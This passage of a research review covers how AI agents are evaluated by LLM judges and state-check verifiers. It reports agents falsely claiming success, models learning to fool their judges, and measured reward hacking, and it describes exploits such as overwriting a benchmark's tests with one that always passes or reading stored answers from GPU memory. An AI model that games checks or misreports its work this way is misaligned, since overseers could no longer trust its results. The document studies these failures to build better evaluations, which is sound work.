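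Advani's explanation is that judges trust confident closing messages. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated failed runs that ended in a claim of success as 0.27 to 0.36 more likely to be complete than failed runs in which the agent admitted defeat. That gap alone is weak evidence, since an admission of failure is a good reason to doubt that the task was completed. In a better test, GPT-4o took runs in which the agent had admitted failure and changed only the wording of the last message, so that it confidently reported success. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 such runs.

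The agent's closing message sways judges, but it can't fully explain their poor performance. When Advani removed it, the average AUROC of the five judges rose only from 0.53 to 0.56. When Advani removed everything the agent had said and left the customer's requests and the tool records, the average was 0.54, still little better than guessing.

Advani's labelling method suggests another reason. Advani searched the closing messages of failed runs for phrases such as "has been cancelled", but didn't check whether the action had taken place. A run in which the agent made a forbidden cancellation and truthfully reported it would therefore count as a false success. The tool record of such a run shows a completed cancellation, so a judge needs the policy to recognize the violation. Advani doesn't report how many of the 616 runs are of this kind.

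### A word-counting classifier

Advani also trained a simple classifier for the same job. It counts words and pairs of words in a run and learns which ones are associated with false claims. On tasks that weren't in its training data, its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the statistical method. A fine-tuned neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. On the runs the judges had evaluated, the classifier's AUROC was 0.83 and the best judge's was 0.64.

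Another of Advani's comparisons exaggerates this advantage. Advani reports that when each method flags the 10% of runs it rates most suspicious, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have found at most about 22% of the false successes in its test by flagging a tenth of the runs. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the share of false successes in this way.

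The classifier may also perform well partly because of how the data was labelled. Its most useful features include phrases that Advani's labelling program searched for, such as "has been" and "successfully". Advani checked for this by removing the 30 strongest features, and AUROC fell by only 0.001. However, the same tasks could appear in both training and testing in that check, so the classifier could have learned to recognise tasks that agents usually fail.

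Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents use simulated apps and record in a database whether they think they succeeded. This record avoids the labelling problem because it requires no phrase matching. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 using the sequence of app calls, and the best judge reached 0.54.

But all 1,879 AppWorld runs were failures. The agent had recorded a success in 1,425 of them and a failure in 454. The classifier had to tell these two groups apart, which meant predicting what the agent would claim. The judges were instead asked whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always "no". A judge that answered "no" every time with the same confidence would have made no mistakes and still scored 0.5. The AppWorld result therefore shows that false claims are common among coding agents too, but it is no evidence that judges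 can't tell success from failure.

The classifier worked nearly as well on models that weren't in its training data as on those that were, but it did poorly in new domains. When trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the other way round, it scored between 0.65 and 0.71, not far above the best judge. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simpler version back to between 0.79 and 0.83. A company that wants to use such a classifier therefore first needs a few hundred runs whose outcomes it has established with a state check or human review.

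## How verifiers are built, and what audits of them found

Whoever writes the state check that supplies those outcomes can make mistakes, as the errors in tau-bench's stored answers showed. The check's design depends on what a finished task produces, such as a changed database, a working program or the answer to a question.

| Design | What the verifier reads | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
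| Comparison with a gold state | The final database or files | Two final states would be right, but the gold annotation contains only one |
| Tests on code | What the agent's program does when it runs | The tests leave out a kind of input |
| Answer matching | The agent's final answer | The answer is correct but worded differently |
| Inspection of application data | Files, settings and databases that an application keeps | An update moves the data elsewhere |
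| Judge agent | Whatever the judge looks up before deciding | The judge looks in the wrong place |

Zhu and colleagues advise that a gold state should cover every outcome that counts as success, as well as the records the agent should have left alone, so that the comparison catches side effects. They also advise making it detailed enough that a trivial change can't match it by accident.

SWE-bench, the benchmark of software issues, uses each project's own tests, including those the developers added when they fixed the issue. Some of these tests fail on the old code and must pass after the agent's change. Others already pass and must keep passing, which catches damage to the rest of the program. Another approach runs the agent's program and a reference program on random inputs and compares the results. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, does this but varies only the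 numbers in the inputs, not the shape or memory layout of the arrays. Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

Answer matching suits tasks where the user wanted the answer itself. A strict rule rejects correct answers that are worded differently, which is one reason the rules for web tasks missed so many successes. If the rule only searches for the right string, it accepts an answer that lists it among wrong ones. For example, an agent could pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks in tau-bench by printing the whole database.

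### Judges that look things up

*AJ-Bench* measures how much querying the environment helps judge agents, using 155 tasks and 516 runs in web research, file and database work, and office programs. For the file, database and office tasks, software repeats the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment to rebuild the final state, and the judge inspects that state with tools. For the research tasks, the judge looks up web pages.

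Tools raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. With tools, GPT-5-mini beat the larger GPT-5 without them (61.0), but not Gemini 3 Pro without them (75.1). More rounds of interaction with the environment helped consistently in the areas tested, but more reasoning did not. GPT-5-mini scored 76.0 at medium reasoning effort and 73.8 at high effort.

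The gains varied widely by task. GPT-5-mini's score rose by 31 points on presentations but by less than two on Postgres databases, where it reached 67.3. About half of the database runs succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would also score about 67. Access to the final state helps little if the judge doesn't know what to query or how to interpret the result. You et al. also found uneven gains when they compared five judge agents on benchmarks that mostly concern preferences, perhaps because a judge of preferences usually has the relevant evidence already.

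The labels in *AJ-Bench* show why verifiers need checking. The office tasks came with scripts that compare the agent's document with a stored one, but the researchers inspected every run of these tasks by hand because such scripts miss details and edge cases. The labels for 27 research runs came from a majority vote of six language models, so on those runs the benchmark measures agreement with those models.

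### What makes a check independent

A verifier can accidentally lose its independence if it relies on something the agent wrote. This happened in CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack web applications. One kind of attack makes a database pause and infers secret information from the delay. The verifier checked for this attack by searching the database log for the pause command, SLEEP, but an agent could include that word in a query without the database executing it. Zhu and colleagues found that this check overstated success by 32.5 points. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve published machine-learning methods, avoids the problem by having a separate evaluator compute each score using standard code and data that the agent never saw, rather than the agent's own code.

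Fixing the criterion before the run keeps it from drifting towards whatever the agent did, which happened with Rosset and colleagues' early rubrics. A judge agent that queries the refund database has independent evidence, but it also needs a criterion set in advance, such as a refund of exactly $40 on this order.

The agent must also have no access to the check or its answers. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, stored its tests in a password-protected archive on the same file system the agent used. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent didn't need the password to replace the tests with one that always passes, and so could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. An earlier version of KernelBench's setup left the correct results in the graphics processor's memory, where the agent's program could read them.

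### Building a verifier for desktop software

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, describe how to build verifiers for 33 desktop applications and 1,000 tasks. An AI agent does most of the work:

1. It lists the parts of an application's state that a program can inspect and finds a way to read each one, for example through saved files, a browser's debugging interface or the database where the application keeps its settings.
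2. It writes small commands called endpoints. Each returns a piece of the state or checks a fact about it, such as whether a tag exists. The applications have about 18 endpoints each on average.
3. It tests the endpoints in the running application, with cases that should pass, cases that should fail, missing files and incomplete requests. It then repairs and retests any that don't work.
4. A task generator proposes things a user might want done, without looking at the endpoints, so that the tasks aren't just the ones that are easy to check. It keeps those whose results a program can inspect, adds endpoints where needed and gives each task about seven checks.

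In one task, the agent starts with an empty scene in the 3D program Blender and must build a simple figure with its head attached to its torso. The checks read the saved file to determine whether each object exists and what it is attached to. The agent's score is the share of checks it passes, but the task counts as complete only if it passes all of them.

Tests of this kind can miss an error if whoever wrote them misunderstood the application. Wei and colleagues therefore had a strong agent attempt 450 simple tasks and saved the final state of each run. A language model then judged every criterion from the transcript, the screenshots and the final state, and the verifier checked the same criteria in the application's data. The two disagreed on at least one criterion in 159 runs. The researchers attributed 76 of these cases to errors in the verifier, and the language model was presumably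 wrong in the other 83.

The repair system could edit the verifier and its documentation but not the saved run, the task or the expected result. It fixed 68 of the 76 cases, 47 of them on the first attempt. In one case, an agent had correctly imported three photos into the program darktable, tagged them and given them star ratings. The verifier marked four of its ten checks as failed because it looked for tag names in the database library.db, while darktable kept them in data.db. The query produced an error, which the verifier counted as a missing tag. After the repair system changed the query, all ten checks passed on the same saved state.

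This method starts from disagreements between the verifier and the language model, so it can't find errors that they share. A repair counts as complete when the two agree, so agreement with people is a better test of whether the repairs helped. Wei and colleagues had people label runs on 120 tasks, and the verifier's agreement with their labels rose from 85.2% before the repairs to 94.1% after.

The final verifier matched the human verdict on 113 of the 120 tasks, and a language-model judge given the same checklist matched it on 95, a gap too large to be due to chance. Before the repairs, the verifier led by only about six points, so most of its final lead came from repairs that a language model had helped to find.

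The judge read the agent's actions and reasoning and could ask for more screenshots, but unlike the verifier, it couldn't query the application. In one spreadsheet task, the agent typed "alpha beta" into a single cell instead of splitting it across two adjacent cells, and the result looked nearly right on screen. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of using code with the benefit of reading the application's data. The *AJ-Bench* results suggest that a judge agent with access to the endpoints might have done better.

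The comparison also left out tasks that suit a judge. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks because code couldn't reliably check the results, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two boxes. Comparing those 17 with the 1,000 understates the omission, because the generator had already selected for results that a program could inspect. The 113 to 95 result therefore applies to tasks with checkable data and provides little evidence about layout or appearance.

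### Tests that fail correct work

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen SWE-bench for unfair tests and vague descriptions to produce the 500-task SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

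In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that a correct fix didn't need. One test file imports a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. In one of these tasks, the developers' original change fixed three issues and came with tests for all three, but the description covered only one.

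The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it selected because a strong model often failed them. It found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the tasks it didn't audit.

Models can pass some of these unfair tests because they have seen the answers in training, while a model that solves the problem independently can fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an edit_only parameter that wasn't in the task description, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

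OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation after a similar audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. Software engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Models can still pass some broken tasks, including some with tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The best models passed 80.3% of all the tasks, so by OpenAI's estimate they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

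Tests that are too strict are also common in training data. *SWE-Gym* is a set of coding tasks for training agents, and *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 of its tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. When a model suspected that a test was too strict, a coding agent wrote a fix that followed the description but differed from the stored solution in the suspect detail, then ran the tests on it. The audit concluded that 1,091 tasks, or 48%, had tests that rejected a valid fix. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one upheld the other 128. Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative fix, but a language model decided that the fix was reasonable. The agents were also searching for such cases, so ordinary runs on these tasks probably fail unfairly much less than 48% of the time.

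Verifiers for web and desktop agents also fail correct runs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined a sample of failed runs from five benchmarks and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In most of these cases, the verifier had rejected a correct run. In the rest, the task no longer worked, for example because a search engine had shut down or a site had begun to block automated visitors. Zhu and colleagues found the same problem in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks, which lowered one agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 points.

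### Tests that pass incorrect work

Tests can also miss faults in an agent's fix. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench and ran them on both the stored solution and the agents' fixes. When the results differed, two of the researchers reviewed the case. They found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 agent fixes that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. One task asked for a curve-fitting function that handles missing values in either of two columns. The original test removed values from both columns together, so a fix that crashed when only one column had gaps still passed.

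Some errors came from the software that reads the test results. When a log entry ran over two lines, the software could record a comment as a test name. Yu and colleagues found such errors in the stored test lists of 271 Verified tasks. Correcting the lists exposed 79 wrong fixes that had passed. Together, the extra tests and the corrected lists exposed 169 wrong fixes, counting each fix once.

A larger audit, *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), looked for faults in 4,487 individual coding runs that had passed their benchmarks' tests. An AI agent compared each run with the task description and wrote a test for any requirement the run seemed to violate. The test counted only if the reference solution passed it and the run failed it. A second agent then checked whether the description called for the behaviour being tested. By this standard, 1,545 of the passing runs (34.4%) were wrong.

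| Benchmark | Passing runs | Found wrong | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5%, 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7%, 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4%, 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7%, 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4%, 16.5% |

OpenAI had suggested that developers write new benchmarks from scratch instead of reusing tests from old projects. Datacurve built DeepSWE this way, but the benchmark's false-pass problem looks worse than that of either SWE-bench version. The agents and tasks differ between benchmarks, so the rates in the table don't measure test quality alone. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve had found wrong verdicts on about a third of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed.

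Yao and colleagues' figures depend heavily on what counts as a requirement. In a smaller version of the audit, they examined a few runs per task and applied the resulting tests to all the other runs. This version rejected 64% of the passing DeepSWE runs instead of 43.5%, and only half of its rejections matched those of the full audit. The researchers attribute this mostly to vague task descriptions, which meant a language model had to decide whether something the reference solution does is required or just one way to do the job.

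*Veritas* (2026) tested verifiers by giving them deliberately wrong results. In 33 of the 146 tau2-bench tasks it audited, the verifier accepted a result that was nearly right but still wrong, although it rejected an agent that did nothing. In another 24, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 6 of 66 verifiers accepted a corrupted output. In a biology task from one of the benchmarks, the agent had to list genes whose activity differed between samples, but the scoring formula did not penalize wrong genes on the list.

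Whether an audit finds verifiers too strict or too lenient depends partly on which tasks or runs it examines. OpenAI's first audit began with tasks that a model often failed, and the study of computer-use benchmarks examined only failed runs, so both were likely to find verifiers that were too strict. Yao and colleagues examined only passing runs and could find only false passes. *Veritas* looked for both kinds of error and found mostly leniency. But *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), in which agents rebuild old software, reports 28 defects in its own verifiers, of which 24 caused correct work to fail and two let incorrect work pass. A benchmark's raw score could therefore be too high or too low, and a one-sided audit can't establish which.

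### Passing the tests and being good enough to use

A fix can pass fair and thorough tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the software. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR measured how often this happens. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and decided whether to accept each one. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

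The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI agents' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for the reviewers' strictness and inconsistency. This narrowed the gap between the agents' test scores and their acceptance rates from 35 points to about 24.

Only some of these rejections show that the tests were wrong. Maintainers rejected some fixes because they didn't solve the issue or broke other code, and the tests should have caught those. They rejected others for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to measure. The agents also had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally revise a fix after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different now.

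METR also had the maintainers review a few fixes that had failed the tests. These fixes covered 27 issues, and the maintainers would have accepted a fix for only one of them. That share is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two results are compatible because OpenAI selected tasks that were likely to be faulty.

### How the errors of judges and verifiers differ

The earlier experiments showed that a judge's errors depend largely on how the work is presented and what evidence is missing. A verifier that inspects the final state gives the same verdict however the agent describes its work. Its errors come from what its author specified or forgot, and they recur whenever a run reaches the same state, so running the agent more often doesn't average them out.

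A verifier error can change how agents rank if it depends on how they solved the task, while an error that fails every agent only lowers their scores. When Yu and colleagues corrected the faults they had found, the corrections affected 24.4% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Agents that remember the stored solution also have an advantage when the tests require details from it.

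Finding a judge's errors usually takes human labels, or experiments that change the order of answers or restore missing evidence. A verifier's developer can find many errors before any agent attempts the task by testing the verifier on results whose correct verdict is known. The verifier should pass the reference solution and a valid alternative. It should fail a nearly correct result and, unless the task called for no change, an unchanged environment.

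A verifier can accept the reference solution and still be faulty. In the software-revival study, some verifiers had accuracy thresholds that the reference program met but that nobody could reach by following the written specification. The researchers found these by solving each case exactly as specified and measuring the error. They also looked for cases where several separately written programs gave the same answer, but it differed from the stored one. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model for a fault in the benchmark.

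Judges can help find verifier errors if they have enough evidence. In the study of computer-use benchmarks, one judge identified 14 of the runs that verifiers had wrongly failed, and another identified 10. Without screenshots, they identified 8 and 6.

Repairing a judge means giving it better evidence, clearer criteria or a different model, then measuring its errors again, since a change that removes false passes may add false fails. Developers can often correct the faulty line in a verifier and rescore every run whose final state is still available, as Wei and colleagues did with the darktable query. Vague task descriptions are harder to repair. The audit of *SWE-Gym* adds the missing requirement to the description without revealing the solution, but agents that worked from the old description have to attempt the task again because they never saw that requirement.

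## Selection and training: what happens when a score is optimised

A judge or verifier that makes few errors can still be unreliable when people use its scores to choose among runs or to train an agent. Errors stay rare when an evaluator scores every run just to measure the agent, but someone who keeps only the highest-scoring of many attempts is more likely to end up with a run that the judge overrated.

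Suppose a shop's AI agent succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a hard refund request. A judge gives every success 8 out of 10 and most failures 3. But 5% of all runs are failures that end with a very convincing account of a refund, and the judge gives those 9. If the pass mark is 5, the judge passes 25% of runs, only five percentage points more than the true success rate. The shop then lets the agent make several attempts and keeps the run with the highest score.

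| Attempts | Judge passes the chosen run | Chosen run succeeded | With a perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 68% | 50% | 59% |
| 8 | 90% | 56% | 83% |
| 16 | 99% | 43% | 97% |
| 32 | 100% | 19% | 100% |

Suppose each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success and a 5% chance of a convincing failure, which the judge always scores above a real success. If the highest-scoring of n attempts is chosen, the probability that it is a success is 0.95ⁿ − 0.75ⁿ, which peaks at seven attempts. With 32 attempts, there is an 81% chance that at least one is a convincing failure, in which case a failure is chosen.

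If the convincing failures also scored 8 and the shop broke ties at random, the success rate would level off at 80%, the judge's precision. The same limit applies to an agent that keeps trying until its tests pass. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, credits Stroebl and colleagues (2024) with showing that no amount of computing power raises this limit. Researchers had already seen the general problem in reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that optimising against an imperfect one makes performance worse in a predictable way.

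Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect on real programs. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged its own work. Hidden tests determined which programs worked. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the tests' pass rate. When Zhou picked a program the judge had accepted from each set of 16, this gap grew to 59 points, but the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. A larger judge choosing from the same programs had a gap of 38 points, or 23 if it had to write its own solution first.

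### Choosing among attempts

Judges can also choose well. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, have a language model pick one of several runs at the same task. Despite the name, it is a judge. Ordinary judges give each run a single number, and on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 this led to ties in 27% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues get finer scores as follows:

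1. The model reads two runs side by side and rates each on a scale with 20 levels. The software averages all the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model puts 60% on level 15 and 40% on level 16, the score is 15.4.
2. The model repeats this eight times for each of three criteria: whether the run meets every requirement, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors. The software averages the results.
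3. The software rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and turns the difference between two runs into a preference, 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are their scores.
4. To save comparisons, the software arranges the runs in a random ring and compares neighbours, so that each run appears once in each position. It then compares the leaders with every other run and submits the run with the highest average preference.

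In one pair of runs, the agent had to speed up a database query, and only one run succeeded. Over 100 repetitions, an ordinary judge using a five-level scale rated the successful run higher 12 times and tied the two runs 88 times. The finer score was higher for the successful run 77 times and for the failed run 23 times. It turned some ties into wrong choices, but still did better than breaking the ties with a coin flip, which would have picked the successful run about 56 times.

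The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model than most of the agents whose runs it compared.

| Benchmark | Runs to choose from | Single attempt | Judge's choice | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | One each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 | 76.1% on average | 78.2% | 84.4% |

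Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so the judge gained about three tasks of a possible eight. On SWE-bench Verified, always submitting Opus 4.5's run would have scored 76.8%, so the judge gained seven tasks out of 500. Either gain could be partly luck. But in the project's first release, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a similar improvement on Terminal-Bench, from 81.8% to 86.4%, with five runs by Claude Opus 4.6.

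These gains were measured with the benchmarks' own tests, which played no part in choosing the runs. The judge's ratings of the chosen runs would have gone up even if it had chosen badly. For this use, the judge only needs to prefer one run to the others, because nobody treats its choice as a verdict that the run succeeded. If all five runs fail, the judge still picks one, and the tests mark it as a failure.

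Many tasks have no such tests. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that using a judge to choose among answers improved responses to open-ended medical and scientific questions. But another language model graded the improvement, so some of it may reflect preferences the two models share.

A judge's overall agreement with people is a poor guide to how well it will pick the best answer. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a judge pick the best of four chat answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but its choices achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect chooser would have made over a random pick. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help to choose among answers to the same prompt. Within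 a prompt, the correlation was 0.27. In a test with two answers per prompt, comparing them directly instead of scoring them separately raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%.

Choosing the correct run is also harder when there are more candidates. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking out a verified run when it was grouped with four to seven flawed runs than when it was paired with one.

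In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict from a coding agent's transcript whether its fix would pass the tests. Using this model to choose among 32 runs raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0%. Versions trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes did worse as the number of runs grew, much like the judge in the invented example. Shum and colleagues explain that a single wrong run with an inflated score is enough to make the selection wrong.

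### Training agents on a score

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each reward with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose two of eight runs succeed, and the verifier passes both and also one of the failed runs. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the mean is 3/8. Subtracting the mean gives each pass +0.625 and each fail −0.375, before the division. Training therefore reinforces the false pass as much as each real success. If the verifier wrongly fails a success, training discourages what the agent did right. If all eight rewards are equal, the agent learns nothing from the group.

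Wang and colleagues trained the same small phone agent with four sources of reward, three times for each source. The tasks came from AndroidWorld, a benchmark with programs that check the phone's state. Each source's precision and recall below are measured against human labels.

| Source of reward | Precision | Recall | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| State checks | 98.6% | 87.2% | 54.6% |
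| GPT-5-mini judge | 86.9% | 93.6% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 93.7% | 75.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 80.2% | 93.6% | 39.9% |

The state checks trained the best agent, but they also measured success, so the agent trained on them had an advantage. The comparison among the judges is fairer. GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL were equally accurate overall, at 88.8%, but GPT-5.2 made more false fails and Qwen2.5-VL more false passes. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 scored 2.7 points higher, which suggests that false passes do more harm than false fails. The evidence is weak, because the scores come from the best point in each training run, and the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. GPT-5-mini had lower precision than GPT-5.2 but trained a better agent, so precision isn't all that matters.

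Combining tests with a model's score may work better than using either alone. Shum and colleagues gave a coding run 1 plus the model's score if it passed the tests, the model's score alone if it failed, and the model's score minus 0.5 if the agent never finished. Since the model's score lies between 0 and 1, a failed run can't get a higher total than one that passed, and the model's score mainly separates runs with the same test result.

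| Reward | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and model score | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Tests alone | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Model score alone | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Score from a poorly calibrated model | 21.0% | 15.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, combining tests with the model's score reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The model's score alone gave faster progress at first but a weaker final result than the combination.

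In an early comparison, two scoring models improved an agent by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when they chose its best run, but training with the second model collapsed. The second model's AUROC was 0.095 lower, and it was poorly calibrated, so its scores were a much worse guide to the chance that a run was correct. Choosing a run depends only on which one scores highest, whereas training uses the score of every run.

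Zhang and colleagues found a related mismatch with judges of written answers. Training on ratings from 0 to 10 produced better models than training on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the ratings weren't consistently more accurate. The ratings produced fewer ties, so the model could learn from more groups of answers.

Other designs let a state check overrule the judge or replace it. In *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains educational agents, the reward is zero if the saved data contain a critical violation. A judge scores the quality of the teaching only in runs without one. *StateForge* (2026) uses no judge, and rewards each change that the task required while penalising unintended ones. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends keeping test results as the basis of the reward where running tests takes little compute, and adding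 model scores where the tests give too little information.

### Random errors and errors that an agent can learn

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, most of them on maths problems. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier is wrong than on whether the model can find the error and repeat it.

Random errors multiply the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers by Youden's J, the same factor by which a judge's errors shrink the gap between two agents. Learning is slower but still goes in the right direction as long as J is positive. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B was less robust and collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed.

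At the same J, false passes lower the trained model's score somewhat more than false fails do. In a coding experiment with J at 0.3, the model scored 14.6% when most of the errors were false passes and 16.0% when most were false fails, compared with 20.8% with correct rewards. False fails still do harm because good work goes unrewarded. In another study, correcting a maths checker's false fails raised the final score from 51.8% to 54.5%.

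False passes that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging. In an arithmetic experiment with one planted error of this kind, the model learned to earn the reward without solving the problems, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with correct rewards.

Tests can also have gaps that a model doesn't learn to exploit. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 short Python exercises, five times with the original tests and five times with far more thorough ones. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, and about half of the false passes were programs with real bugs. But on new problems the two versions differed by only 0.2 points, and the data ruled out a loss of more than about 0.75 points from using the original tests. False passes were as common at the start of training as later, so the model seems to have made ordinary mistakes that the weak tests missed.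 Two other small models gave similar results. These results suggest that missing ordinary mistakes on short exercises does little harm, but the training lasted only 400 steps, and a stronger agent with more freedom might find the gaps.

A model trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to exploit the judge's blind spots more easily than it learns to do the task. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were actually correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's pass rate didn't rise faster than accuracy, so rewarding the judge's verdicts caused the inflated pass rate.

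After training, even a panel of three judges from different model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Requiring a judge to write down its own answer before using the one under evaluation cut its false-pass rate from 72% to 1%. Zhou had kept the model's accuracy low by limiting its reasoning, which left many wrong answers to reward. When the model could reason at length and answered most problems correctly, the gap was only about 9 to 13 points.

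The same risk probably applies to agents, because their judges also tend to make a consistent kind of error. *OSReward* (2026) found that judges of computer-use agents mainly err by accepting incomplete tasks, and rely on the agent's text more than the screen. An agent rewarded by such a judge can increase its reward by writing a better closing message. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes two countermeasures: passing a run only if repeated verdicts are unanimous, and retraining the reward model on the agent's latest runs. It lists keeping a judge reliable throughout long training as an open problem.

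### Detecting reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the task's author intended. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, compared ways to detect it in coding agents. They gave agents 154 hard programming problems in a workspace where cheating was possible, and held back up to 30% of the tests. The detection methods were these held-out tests, an automatic check for changes to the test files, and language-model judges that read the final program. A person reviewed the cases that any of these methods flagged.

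On problems with clear, fair tests, the commercial agents Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI cheated in 0.7% to 2.1% of runs. On nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers, the rates were 22% to 44%. Unfair tests may therefore encourage cheating, in addition to rejecting correct work, although nine problems are too few for a good estimate.

The judges were the best detectors. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, and GPT-4.1 made no known errors. The held-out tests added little, because they flagged a few genuine attempts that had missed an edge case and passed three programs that used shortcuts instead of a general solution. The file check flagged six runs in which Gemini had solved the problem correctly and then deleted a test file, apparently while tidying up.

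These results depend on very few cases. The judges' test set contained 12 cases of reward hacking, and the published rates imply that only about four were on clear problems. Reviewers only spot-checked the runs that nothing had flagged, so the detectors may have missed other cases.

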